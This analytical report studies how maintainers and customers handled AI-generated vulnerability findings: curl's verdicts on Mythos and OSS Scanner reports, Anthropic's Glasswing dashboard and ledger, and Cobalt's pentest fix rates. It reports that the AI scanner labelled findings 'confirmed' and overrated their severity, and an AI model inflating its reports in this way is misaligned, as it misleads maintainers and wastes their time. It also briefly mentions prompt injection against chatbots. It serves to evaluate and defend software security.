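In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public immediately. Anthropic offered some open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never got to use it himself. Instead, someone who had access ran it on curl and sent him the results on May 6.

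*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes how the curl team assessed an AI analysis that listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The word amused Stenberg, since only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. It judged another to be just a bug and the other three to be false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The acceptance rate was 20%, but with five findings, a single changed verdict would move it by 20 percentage points.

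The same analysis listed about twenty further bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found hardly any false positives among these and said the bugs were very well explained. Counting only the five claims would miss most of what curl got out of the scan.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He said other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He also gave the main reason to be cautious about this comparison, that the easy bugs were still there when the earlier tools were used. Even a better tester will find less than the first one did if the codebase has already been searched well.

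### November 2026: forty-five claims

The larger test came in the autumn through OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for important open-source projects that apply. Max Dymond of the curl team applied in late October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the service sends its findings straight to maintainers without requiring anyone at Anthropic to review them first. Early on November 5, curl received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team left for later.

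In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts on all 45 reports. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one reported as medium. It judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs. Stenberg called the remaining report "completely wrong" because its proposed change would have replaced correct code with code that had the weakness described in the report.

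These verdicts give three quite different rates:

- **11%** (5 of 45) is the acceptance rate. It answers the question of how often curl agreed that a claimed vulnerability was one.
- **91%** (41 of 45) is the share that pointed to a real problem. It answers the question of how often a maintainer who opened one of these reports found something wrong with the code.
- **73%** (30 of 41) is the share of real problems that curl had dealt with when Stenberg wrote, 13 days after the email. It mostly answers the question of how quickly the team works and what it considers worth repairing.

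The third rate could change, since the 11 remaining problems were still open and curl may well fix them. The 30 repairs amount to 67% of all 45 reports, six times the acceptance rate. Unlike the invented bank, curl also fixes findings it hasn't accepted. At most five of the repairs were for accepted vulnerabilities, so at least 25 were for findings the team had rejected as vulnerabilities.

Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Comparison with other reporters supports both points. The 11% is below curl's average for 2026, but the 91% is far above the roughly 60% of ordinary reports that point to something real. Duplicates may explain part of the gap between 91% and 60%, because researchers who run the same tools tend to report the same flaws, while a single batch from one scanner should contain few repeats.

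The acceptance rate also depends on how findings are labelled. If Anthropic had sent the same findings but filed the 36 under "ordinary bugs", next to the 23 already there, curl would have accepted five of nine claimed vulnerabilities, or 56%. This would have helped curl's team, who would have had fewer security claims to assess urgently, but the scanner would not have found anything different. The May analysis listed about four-fifths of its findings as ordinary bugs, and the November batch listed only a third, so their acceptance rates wouldn't be comparable even if the same model had produced both.

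### A bar that moves

Curl was also making it harder for a report to count as a vulnerability. The team had decided to raise the requirements for "low" gradually, and Stenberg says that it now dismisses far-fetched problems more often. The same report could therefore have earned a CVE in spring but been treated as just a bug by autumn.

He gives his reasons in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). AI models try odd combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and often no real program would use the combination that caused it. He argues that giving such a flaw a CVE protects nobody and makes work for curl and everyone who has to respond to the announcement. The team considered dismissing all low-severity issues but decided it couldn't, because if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, somebody else can issue one on appeal.

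This is a sensible policy, but it makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because the team changed its standard partly in response to the number of reports it had to handle. Stenberg says that an "avalanche" of reports was the whole reason for another new rule, in force since October 26, under which people must report low and medium problems in public and send only high and critical ones privately. When the team confirms a vulnerability, it has to write an advisory as well as fix the bug, so an overloaded team has a reason to say "just a bug". There is no sign that curl abuses this. The discussions are public, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites people to challenge the verdicts and says that the team will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case.

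If the team had accepted two more of the 36 bugs, the rate for the batch would have been 7 of 45, or 15.6%, the same as the rate for all reports in April. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 36 would have passed under the old standard. If at least two would have, the 11% is no evidence that the scanner was worse than the people who reported flaws in spring.

### Counting too early

Some commentators cited curl's verdicts before the full set was available. On November 9, the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's wider programme for finding flaws with AI. One of its main points was that curl had decided 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. Two days later, Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the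 count and added that the team had confirmed six as low severity.

The interim rejection rate was 56% and the final one was 89% (40 of 45 reports), so the critics had understated their case. The interim rate was probably lower because of censoring, meaning that some reports had no verdict yet. Stenberg had been posting the reports a few at a time over several days to spare his colleagues, and the 19 rejections and six confirmations account for only 25 of the 34 reports in the interim count. If the other nine were still waiting for a verdict, the rejection rate among the decided reports was already 76%. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities also fell from six to five, so the team probably changed its mind about one, unless the earlier count had included a report from somebody else.

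The word "rejected" was the more misleading part. Of the 40 reports that the team finally turned down as vulnerabilities, 36 described real bugs, but a reader who learns that curl rejected 19 of 34 reports will probably assume that the 19 were worthless. The interim count overstated how often the scanner's reports were vulnerabilities and didn't show how many described real bugs, which most readers would have wanted to know.

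### One finding that outweighs the batch

Seven weeks before the batch arrived, curl received a more serious report, which Stenberg credits to Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used OSS Scanner. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. In the worst case, a malicious server could have run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it.

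The team confirmed the flaw within hours on September 15 and rated it high. It was the third curl vulnerability since 2021 to get that rating. Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that the team didn't rate it critical because an attack would need many conditions to hold at once and would most likely just crash the program. The team moved its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

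Adding this finding to the November batch would raise the acceptance rate from 11% to 13% (6 of 46). One more low-severity flaw would raise it by the same amount without changing curl's release schedule.

The scanner does not deserve all the credit, however. Tong, a researcher, sent this report, and Stenberg praised both the write-up and the accompanying demonstration, while the 45 arrived by automated email. Tong probably accounts for some of the difference in presentation. The difference in severity may be luck, or the result of choosing the best finding from many.

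According to its summary, the May scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a class that includes use-after-free flaws like this one. If this flaw was already in the code at that time, the scan missed one of the worst in curl for years, and its 20% acceptance rate could not show that.

### What makes a report usable

Stenberg has read well over a thousand vulnerability reports, and his advice to researchers is mostly about saving the recipient's time. He wants the first paragraph to be a short explanation, written by a person, of what is wrong and what harm it could do. A reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. He then wants a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the problem. The team needs one to check the claim and test the repair, so if the report doesn't include one, the team has to write it. He also asks for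 a patch, even an imperfect one, since getting 80% of the way still helps. He hardly cares how the reporter found the flaw.

Reproducers used to be the hard part of a report, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that a prompt or two now produces good ones. AI has also made reports too long. They run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and Stenberg thinks people still write much more concise ones. Many of the 45 findings came with a patch, and some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

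Better write-ups might not get many more reports accepted as vulnerabilities, though, because a clear report also makes it clear when a flaw is harmless.

The maintainers' time limits all of these counts. In his October slides, Stenberg estimates that a report takes hours or days to assess, and says that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Even at two hours each, the 45 reports would have taken 90 hours, more than two working weeks for one person. They revealed five low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 bugs that, as far as anyone knows, no user had run into. Other people's reports also kept coming. In the first half of the year, curl was already receiving more than one a day. Stenberg was spending most of his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

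The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. That report could not have been accepted until August, no matter how good it was. The maintainers came back rested and said they would probably do it again. Stenberg writes that curl joined OSS Scanner willingly and that the reports help improve the code, but that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

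## Project Glasswing: from 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The curl team's 45 reports came from an offshoot of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have AI models as capable as Mythos. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partner organisations ran an early version of the model, Mythos Preview, on their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers.

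The partners' results are mostly private, but for the open-source work Anthropic publishes a count for almost every stage, from the model's initial candidates to patches. Two years earlier, Feffer and colleagues had found that most red-teaming reports lacked such counts.

### The dashboard, stage by stage

Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates on its disclosure dashboard as of November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that a Claude model produced, before any triage. Some candidates date from November 2025, months before Glasswing began.

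Candidates reach maintainers by two routes. On the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, and 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers this way. On the second, Anthropic sends findings straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because they asked for everything. It had sent 3,225 of these findings and warns that they may include false positives.

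The dashboard's figures were quite different in spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the main figures for May 22, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives the rest of that day's counts.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
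|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (90.9% of reported) | 3,635 (71.5% of reported) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reported) | 629 (12.4% of reported) |

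"Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has replied, and the reply could be a rejection. The dashboard therefore has no acceptance rate, which is the figure curl's records supply best. "Patched" means that a patch appeared after Anthropic sent the report, whether or not the maintainer answered. This status doesn't establish that the report prompted the patch, since another researcher may have reported the same flaw earlier.

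The 629 patches are 12.4% of the reports but only 1.7% of the candidates. Two delays lower the second figure by about the same amount: Anthropic had reported only 13.4% of its candidates, and maintainers had patched only 12.4% of the reports they received. The 12.4% is the better measure of how maintainers respond, because they can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to them.

### What the 94.2% covers

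The 94.2% figure, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate, measures precision. It includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, although a maintainer may have little use for either.

Anthropic includes them because the security firms decide whether a finding is real before the maintainers have seen it, and only the maintainers can say later whether they knew about the bug or plan to repair it. Anthropic adds that a firm may have made a mistake. It calls the number of true positives just "one proxy for impact" and the number of patches a more reliable one, though a lagging indicator because patches take a long time to create.

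A small test shows how much duplicates can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition counts duplicates as true positives, which gives a rate of 99%, but only 88% of the findings met the criteria for disclosure.

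A finding can also be real but less serious than the model claimed. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers seem to have been stricter still. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ratings of published findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually rate a finding when they publish an advisory, so these findings may not be representative of the rest.

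The 94.2% also may not apply to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) makes this point. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. In May, only about 150 of the 1,900 reviewed candidates were rated below high, although such candidates made up 73% of the total.

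The same gap affects the fix rate. Of the 5,087 reports in the denominator, 3,225 (63%) went out without review, so nobody knows how many were valid. If many of them were false, maintainers were right not to patch them, and the patch rate for real flaws is higher than 12.4%.

### Old reports and new ones

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days its disclosure policy allowed them. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

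The first reason is censoring, and comparing the two dates gives a rough sense of its effect. By November 2, every report Anthropic had sent by May 22 was at least 164 days old, while some newer reports were only days old. The dashboard doesn't show how the 629 patches divide between the two groups. But suppose maintainers had patched 6.1% of the 3,491 reports added since May, the same share as they had patched of the first 1,596 when those were new. That would account for about 212 patches, leaving 417 for the first batch, whose fix rate would have risen from 6% to 26%. The pooled rate of 12.4% would be less than half of that because more than two-thirds of the reports are recent.

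The 26% is only an illustration. Many of the newer reports have been open for longer than the first batch had been in May, so maintainers have probably patched more than 6.1% of them, which leaves fewer patches for the first batch. From the counts alone, the first batch's fix rate could be anywhere from 6%, if maintainers have patched none of it since May, to 39%, if all 629 patches belong to it. The pooled rate understates the eventual one because maintainers can still fix open reports and rarely have to reopen fixed ones. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of reports at least 90 days old that maintainers patched within 90 days.

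Anthropic also changed what it counts. In the November update, the totals for all reports, acknowledged reports and reports sent directly were lower than on October 2. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in early October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly. The November figure is about 1,700 lower. Adding 1,700 reports back to the denominator would reduce the patch share to about 9%. The May figures probably still include some duplicates, so part of the rise from 6.1% to 12.4% may come from removing duplicates from the later count.

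Censoring distorts repair times as well. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only the 75 of 530 reported bugs at those severities that maintainers had already patched, which were bound to be the quicker ones to fix.

The patch rates suggest that maintainers deal with serious flaws first. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious reports (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). This split is approximate because the severity ratings come from a mixture of Claude, the firms and the maintainers. If Anthropic sends a larger share of minor findings, its overall fix rate will probably fall even if maintainers treat each kind of report as before.

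Some commentators treated the May snapshot as a rate of progress. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* covers a study by the security company Tuskira, which compared about 25 reported vulnerabilities a day with one and a half repairs and called the ratio, 16.5 to one, a measure of the imbalance. But that ratio is 1,596 total reports divided by 97 total repairs, and the same calculation gives 8.1 for November. A ratio of running totals starts high in any new programme because the first reports always precede the first repairs, so its size in the ninth week is weak evidence of whether maintainers will keep up.

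Censoring can't as easily explain the drop in acknowledgements, from 91% of reports to 71%. Tuskira found that maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report in spring. At that speed, most reports sent even a week before November 2 should have been acknowledged by then. Yet if the two dates are comparable, maintainers acknowledged only about 63% of the reports added since May. They may be tired of replying. Anthropic was also writing to 680 projects by then, up from 281, and the newer ones may have fewer people to answer. Both explanations concern the recipients, and either is a worse sign for future repairs than the low patch count.

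### 217 fixes or 629?

A week after the November update, VulnCheck published Garrity's critique, which called the results "a staggering failure". Garrity doesn't dispute that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities, but he objects that Anthropic launched Glasswing with a claim of thousands of serious flaws and little evidence, and that the evidence since then has been thin. By his count, only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were marked "fixed", 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by 11,813. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity found it odd that the true positive rate had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% over the same period.

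Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, almost three times as many. Both numbers can be correct because the ledger and the dashboard count different things.

The ledger has 7,349 entries, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry consists of a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows a status and a severity rating. The name of the project and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. Under the policy in force in 2026, the window would generally close 90 days after the report or 45 days after a patch.

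The "fixed" status seems to appear only at this last stage. The ledger doesn't name a project until the window closes, and in September Garrity could tell that the 202 fixed entries belonged to 113 projects. A flaw that a maintainer has already repaired would therefore stay "disclosed" until Anthropic publishes it. The totals support this reading. In November the ledger had 4,866 disclosed entries and 217 fixed ones, 5,083 in total, and the dashboard showed 5,087 reports. Because these totals nearly match, the missing 412 patches are most likely among the entries still marked "disclosed".

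The gap has existed since the ledger began:

| Count | Marked fixed in the ledger | Patched according to the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May and early June | 27 | 97 |
| Early September | 202 | 421 |
| November 2 | 217 | 629 |

The ledger gained 15 fixes in the autumn, while the dashboard gained 208. The ledger mainly records how many repaired findings Anthropic has made public, so it does not support Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled.

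The disclosure rules don't explain the whole gap. Maintainers had patched at least 421 findings by September 8, when Garrity published his analysis. The 45 days after that date ended on October 23, so nearly all of those findings should have been public by November 2, but at least 204 were not. Anthropic may have extended some of the windows, but it had also fallen behind. Garrity had noticed ten findings past the 90-day deadline as early as June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the deadline without publication. It gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish the reports.

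Part of Garrity's criticism therefore still stands. Nobody outside Anthropic can use the ledger to check 412 of the 629 patches, and since Anthropic finds some patches by searching with Claude, the total could be too high or too low. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully. His own research is somewhat reassuring, though. He had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, based on public advisories, code changes and the ledger. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers often publish one with the fix, so 442 CVEs would be surprising if maintainers had fixed only 217 flaws.

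His argument about duplicates is weaker, because "duplicate" in the ledger means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. In September he had warned that the longer Anthropic held on to findings, the more likely somebody else was to find and fix the flaws first, and he took the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 as confirmation. But a bug that an outsider had already reported would go under "withdrawn" or carry a separate verdict, so the jump shows that Anthropic was poor at recognising its own repeats.

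That is a fault too, and maintainers paid for it. The number of new duplicates nearly matches the drop of about 1,700 in directly sent reports, so most of the repeats had probably gone out without review. In that case roughly a third of the direct reports were about a bug that Anthropic was also reporting elsewhere in the pile. It would also explain why the true positive rate could rise while duplicates multiplied, since findings that skipped the firms' review don't enter that rate at all. (Had the firms reviewed them, the duplicates would have counted as real anyway.)

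Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve.

News coverage added some errors. Poireault wrote that Anthropic had reported "almost 13% (4866)" of the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. The correct share is 92%, while 13% is the share of all 37,966 candidates. He also put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they are 0.57%. He described the 5,276 as validated, although Anthropic had sent many of them without review. Help Net Security called all 1,596 reports from May verified, but outside firms or Anthropic had checked only 467. Its other article on the May figures said that Mythos had scanned 281 projects, which was the number that had received reports. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000. DIGIT, by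 contrast, printed the 217 next to the 629 and told readers that they measured different things.

### If nobody exploits the flaw

Garrity also asks whether Anthropic's findings are useful to attackers. VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited includes only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. One of the two, in the publishing software Ghost, let a stranger read a website's database without logging in.

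Exploitation of a flaw is strong evidence that the flaw mattered, because it shows that someone could reach the faulty code on a real system and thought it worth the effort. The absence of exploitation is much harder to interpret, because the purpose of finding a flaw early is to prevent exploitation.

Imagine two scanners that each find 100 flaws. Attackers would have used all of the first scanner's flaws within a year, but the maintainers patch them and users install the updates in time. The second scanner's flaws are in code that no attacker can reach. Both scanners end the year with no exploited findings. If the maintainers had been slower, attackers would have used some of the first scanner's flaws, and that scanner would have scored better. A count of exploited findings can therefore raise a red team's score when recipients fail to act in time, whereas a fix rate lowers it.

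Mythos Preview built a working attack that exploits a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The attack let its user forge security certificates, which a criminal could use to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw. It isn't one of the two in VulnCheck's catalogue, but that seems a poor reason to rate the finding lower.

Timing and secrecy lower the count further. Most of the reported flaws were still secret in November, so attackers could exploit them only if they found them independently. Many of the CVEs were only months old, and catalogues omit attacks that haven't been noticed.

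The figure still has some value. Not everyone has installed the released patches, as Anthropic points out, and attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was. If Anthropic's findings were unusually dangerous, some attackers would probably target systems that hadn't updated. Judging whether 0.45% is high or low would require comparing Anthropic's CVEs with others of the same age, severity and type of software. If attackers exploited the others much more often, that would count against Anthropic's severity ratings.

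Garrity's remaining figure is that the 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. CVE counts can leave out many repaired bugs because maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory. The curl team's handling of its 45 reports shows that maintainers can repair dozens of bugs without issuing advisories for most of them.

### The limits of review, and OSS Scanner

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but it had already explained the gap between candidates and fixes on its dashboard, where it calls human triage "the rate limiting step". It repeated the point on October 8 in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By then its models had produced over 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000.

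Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers all of its candidates at the pace it had kept until then. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, the remaining 32,879 candidates would take more than four years to report. Triage would rule out many of them, which would shorten the wait, but the models were also adding about 91 new candidates a day.

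Reporting confirmed flaws to maintainers is also slow. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs it has not yet had the capacity to report. It also tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings, so some of the delay is meant to avoid overloading them.

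Companies that scan their own code face fewer of these steps. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with 97 patches in the open-source programme by about the same date. The tool ran on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The number of flaws the businesses found but didn't patch is unknown, so these figures don't show whether their fix rate was higher. The difference does fit the pattern at Facebook, where programmers fixed far more of Infer's findings when the reports concerned code they were working on.

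In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to help maintainers by putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, whose purposes include grants for patching live vulnerabilities.

With OSS Scanner, Anthropic instead leaves the review to the maintainers. *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and how it should rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. Garrity objects that this shifts validation onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. Maintainers do have to volunteer, though, and some like the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people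 and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer".

His praise and the penetration testers' 99% contrast with the result at curl, whose team accepted five of 45 reports as vulnerabilities. But the testers looked only at findings of high and critical severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 reports as low severity. The testers also applied Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, while the curl team applied its own, stricter definition of a vulnerability.

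OSS Scanner will make the programme harder to measure because it sends findings straight to projects. Only the maintainers then know whether a finding was real, and few of them publish their verdicts as curl's do. When outside firms review a finding, Anthropic learns the result and can publish it.

Deadlines will also differ between reviewed and unreviewed findings. For flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and to 45 for everything else. It argues that a flaw one model can find will not stay secret for long. Findings that nobody has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, will have no deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. Comparing the two groups' fix rates 60 days after reporting would then mean comparing maintainers who are past their deadline with maintainers who never had one.

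## Penetration tests of AI applications: what paying customers fix

Customers of Cobalt, a large penetration testing company, have left most of the serious flaws in their AI applications unfixed, even though they paid to find them. In a penetration test, or pentest, a company pays a red team to attack its product for an agreed period and list the flaws it finds. Companies that pay for this are more willing to receive reports than the volunteers Project Glasswing often reports to, who have to find time for the repairs.

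Cobalt runs more than 5,000 pentests a year, according to its *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). The Cyentia Institute, a security data research firm, independently analyses the results for an annual report, but Cobalt supplies the data, and its testers decide what counts as a finding and how serious it is. Cobalt also has a commercial interest in the report's contents because it sells tests of AI applications, and its *Software Services* page uses the low fix rate as a selling point.

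### How a finding becomes "Fixed"

Cobalt's *Finding States* describes how a finding is handled. A tester posts a possible flaw with a provisional severity. If the testers confirm the flaw, they settle its severity based on how likely an attack is and how much it would hurt the business. The finding then becomes "Pending Fix". The customer can repair the flaw and submit it for a retest, or mark it "Accepted Risk", Cobalt's version of "won't fix", and give a reason.

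The tester who reported a flaw also retests it, which takes up to seven days, according to Cobalt's *Remediate Findings*. The finding becomes "Fixed" if the tester can no longer reproduce the problem and returns to "Pending Fix" if the problem persists. A customer therefore can't mark its own repair as a success, which makes this a stricter standard than Anthropic's "patched" or Cursor's "resolved". It still falls short of a verified fix because the tester doesn't have to try close variants of the attack.

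Only the testers can mark a finding "Declined", though the customer can ask them to look at it again. If they still uphold a finding that the customer considers worthless, the customer has to accept the risk or leave the finding pending. Cobalt's data therefore has no real acceptance rate, and disagreements about quality look like failures to fix.

Some repairs may also go unrecorded. Retests are free for six or twelve months, depending on the customer's plan, but only until ten days before the contract ends. In one of Cobalt's examples, a test starts on December 20 and free retesting ends the next day, two weeks before the test ends, unless the customer signs a new contract. A customer that repairs a flaw after its free period could easily leave it marked "Pending Fix", at least until its next pentest, when the testers check old findings again.

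The published rates count "resolved" findings. These probably exclude accepted risks, since Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes companies that accept the risk of leaving flaws "unresolved". The word is still slightly ambiguous, because Cobalt's *Finding States* (2023), an older version of the same page, used "Resolved" for a group of three states. If that group included accepted risks, the rates would overstate the number of repairs.

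### The figures and what they can be compared with

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 16,000 tests at over 2,700 organisations across ten years, though Cobalt began testing applications built on language models only in 2022. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations across five years. In the table, "serious" flaws are those the testers rated high or critical. An API is an interface that programs use to exchange data.

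| Share resolved | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings in AI applications | 21% | 38% |
| Serious findings in APIs | Over 75% | 77% |
| Serious findings in all tests | 69% | About 50% |
| All findings in all tests | 48% | 52% |
| Serious findings at the typical organisation | At least 90% | 86% |

The 86% is a median across organisations, so each organisation counts once, however many findings it has. The 69% pools the findings of all organisations. Suppose two customers have ten serious findings each and fix nine, while a third has 100 and fixes 40. The median customer has fixed 90% of its findings, but together the three have fixed only 58 of 120, or 48%. In *The State of Pentesting Report*, on Cobalt's blog, Cyentia co-founder Wade Baker describes a similar pattern in the real data, where most firms with hundreds or thousands of findings had fixed only some of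 them.

The apparent rise from 69% to 86% may not reflect a real improvement. In the 2025 data, 57% of organisations had resolved at least 90% of their serious findings, so the median organisation had resolved at least 90%. By this measure, the rate fell slightly, to 86%.

The drop from 69% to about 50% is just as doubtful. Baker says the share of serious findings that customers resolve has stayed at about half for years. The 2025 report also gave 55% as the share of serious findings resolved in each calendar year, and the 2026 figure seems to continue that series. The safest comparison for AI applications is with another kind of test in the same year. Customers resolved serious flaws in APIs twice as often as those in AI applications.

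The AI rates also rest on few findings. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives the frequency and severity of several types of flaw, and its percentages are consistent with a total of about 402 AI findings. Testers rated 32% of AI findings as serious, so a 38% fix rate would mean about 50 of 129 serious findings were fixed. Chance alone could shift such a rate by eight percentage points either way, or by more if many of the findings came from a few customers. Cobalt's chart of AI findings for 2024 is consistent with a total of about 165, of which some 53 would be serious. The increase from 21% to 38% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

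Brinkley also writes that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one that a customer fixes, but the 38.4% fix rate he reports works out to 1.6.

### Why customers leave AI flaws open

In Cobalt's April 2026 press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low fix rate largely to problems inside language models, which customers often can't fix themselves. In SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), he said that a company using someone else's model depends entirely on that supplier for repairs.

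When a customer rents its model from another company, the fix rate can also depend on that company. Suppose a travel agency rents a model for its booking assistant, and the testers find a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. The agency agrees that this is a flaw and reports it to the model's developer, which releases a more resistant version nine months later. The finding counts against the agency for those nine months, even though the developer caused the delay.

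Other flaws may have no known fix. Brinkley says there is no single patch for prompt injection, the kind of attack that fooled the invented bank's chatbot. Developers can strip dangerous characters from an ordinary web form, but a model has to interpret the text it receives, so they can't clean that text the same way.

Customers can't fix a flaw themselves if the repair depends on a supplier or doesn't exist. We can estimate how common such flaws would have to be to explain the whole gap in fix rates between AI applications and APIs. If customers fixed 77% of the AI flaws they could fix and none of the others, an overall fix rate of 38% would mean that they couldn't fix about half of all serious AI flaws. This is conceivable for the 2026 data, since Brinkley's figures imply that about 40% of serious AI findings were prompt injections.

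For the 2025 report, the same calculation gives 72%, which is hard to believe. The most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024 was SQL injection, at 19.4%. In this attack, someone enters database commands into an input field, and developers have known how to prevent it for decades. Another 14.5% of findings involved applications that passed the model's output to other software without checking it. Stored cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page, accounted for 9.7%, and overloading the model with requests for 5.5%. Together, these flaws made up 49% of the findings, and customers could have dealt with all of them themselves. The chart covers every level of severity, so the mix may have been different among serious flaws. If it wasn't, customers must also have neglected many flaws that they could have repaired.

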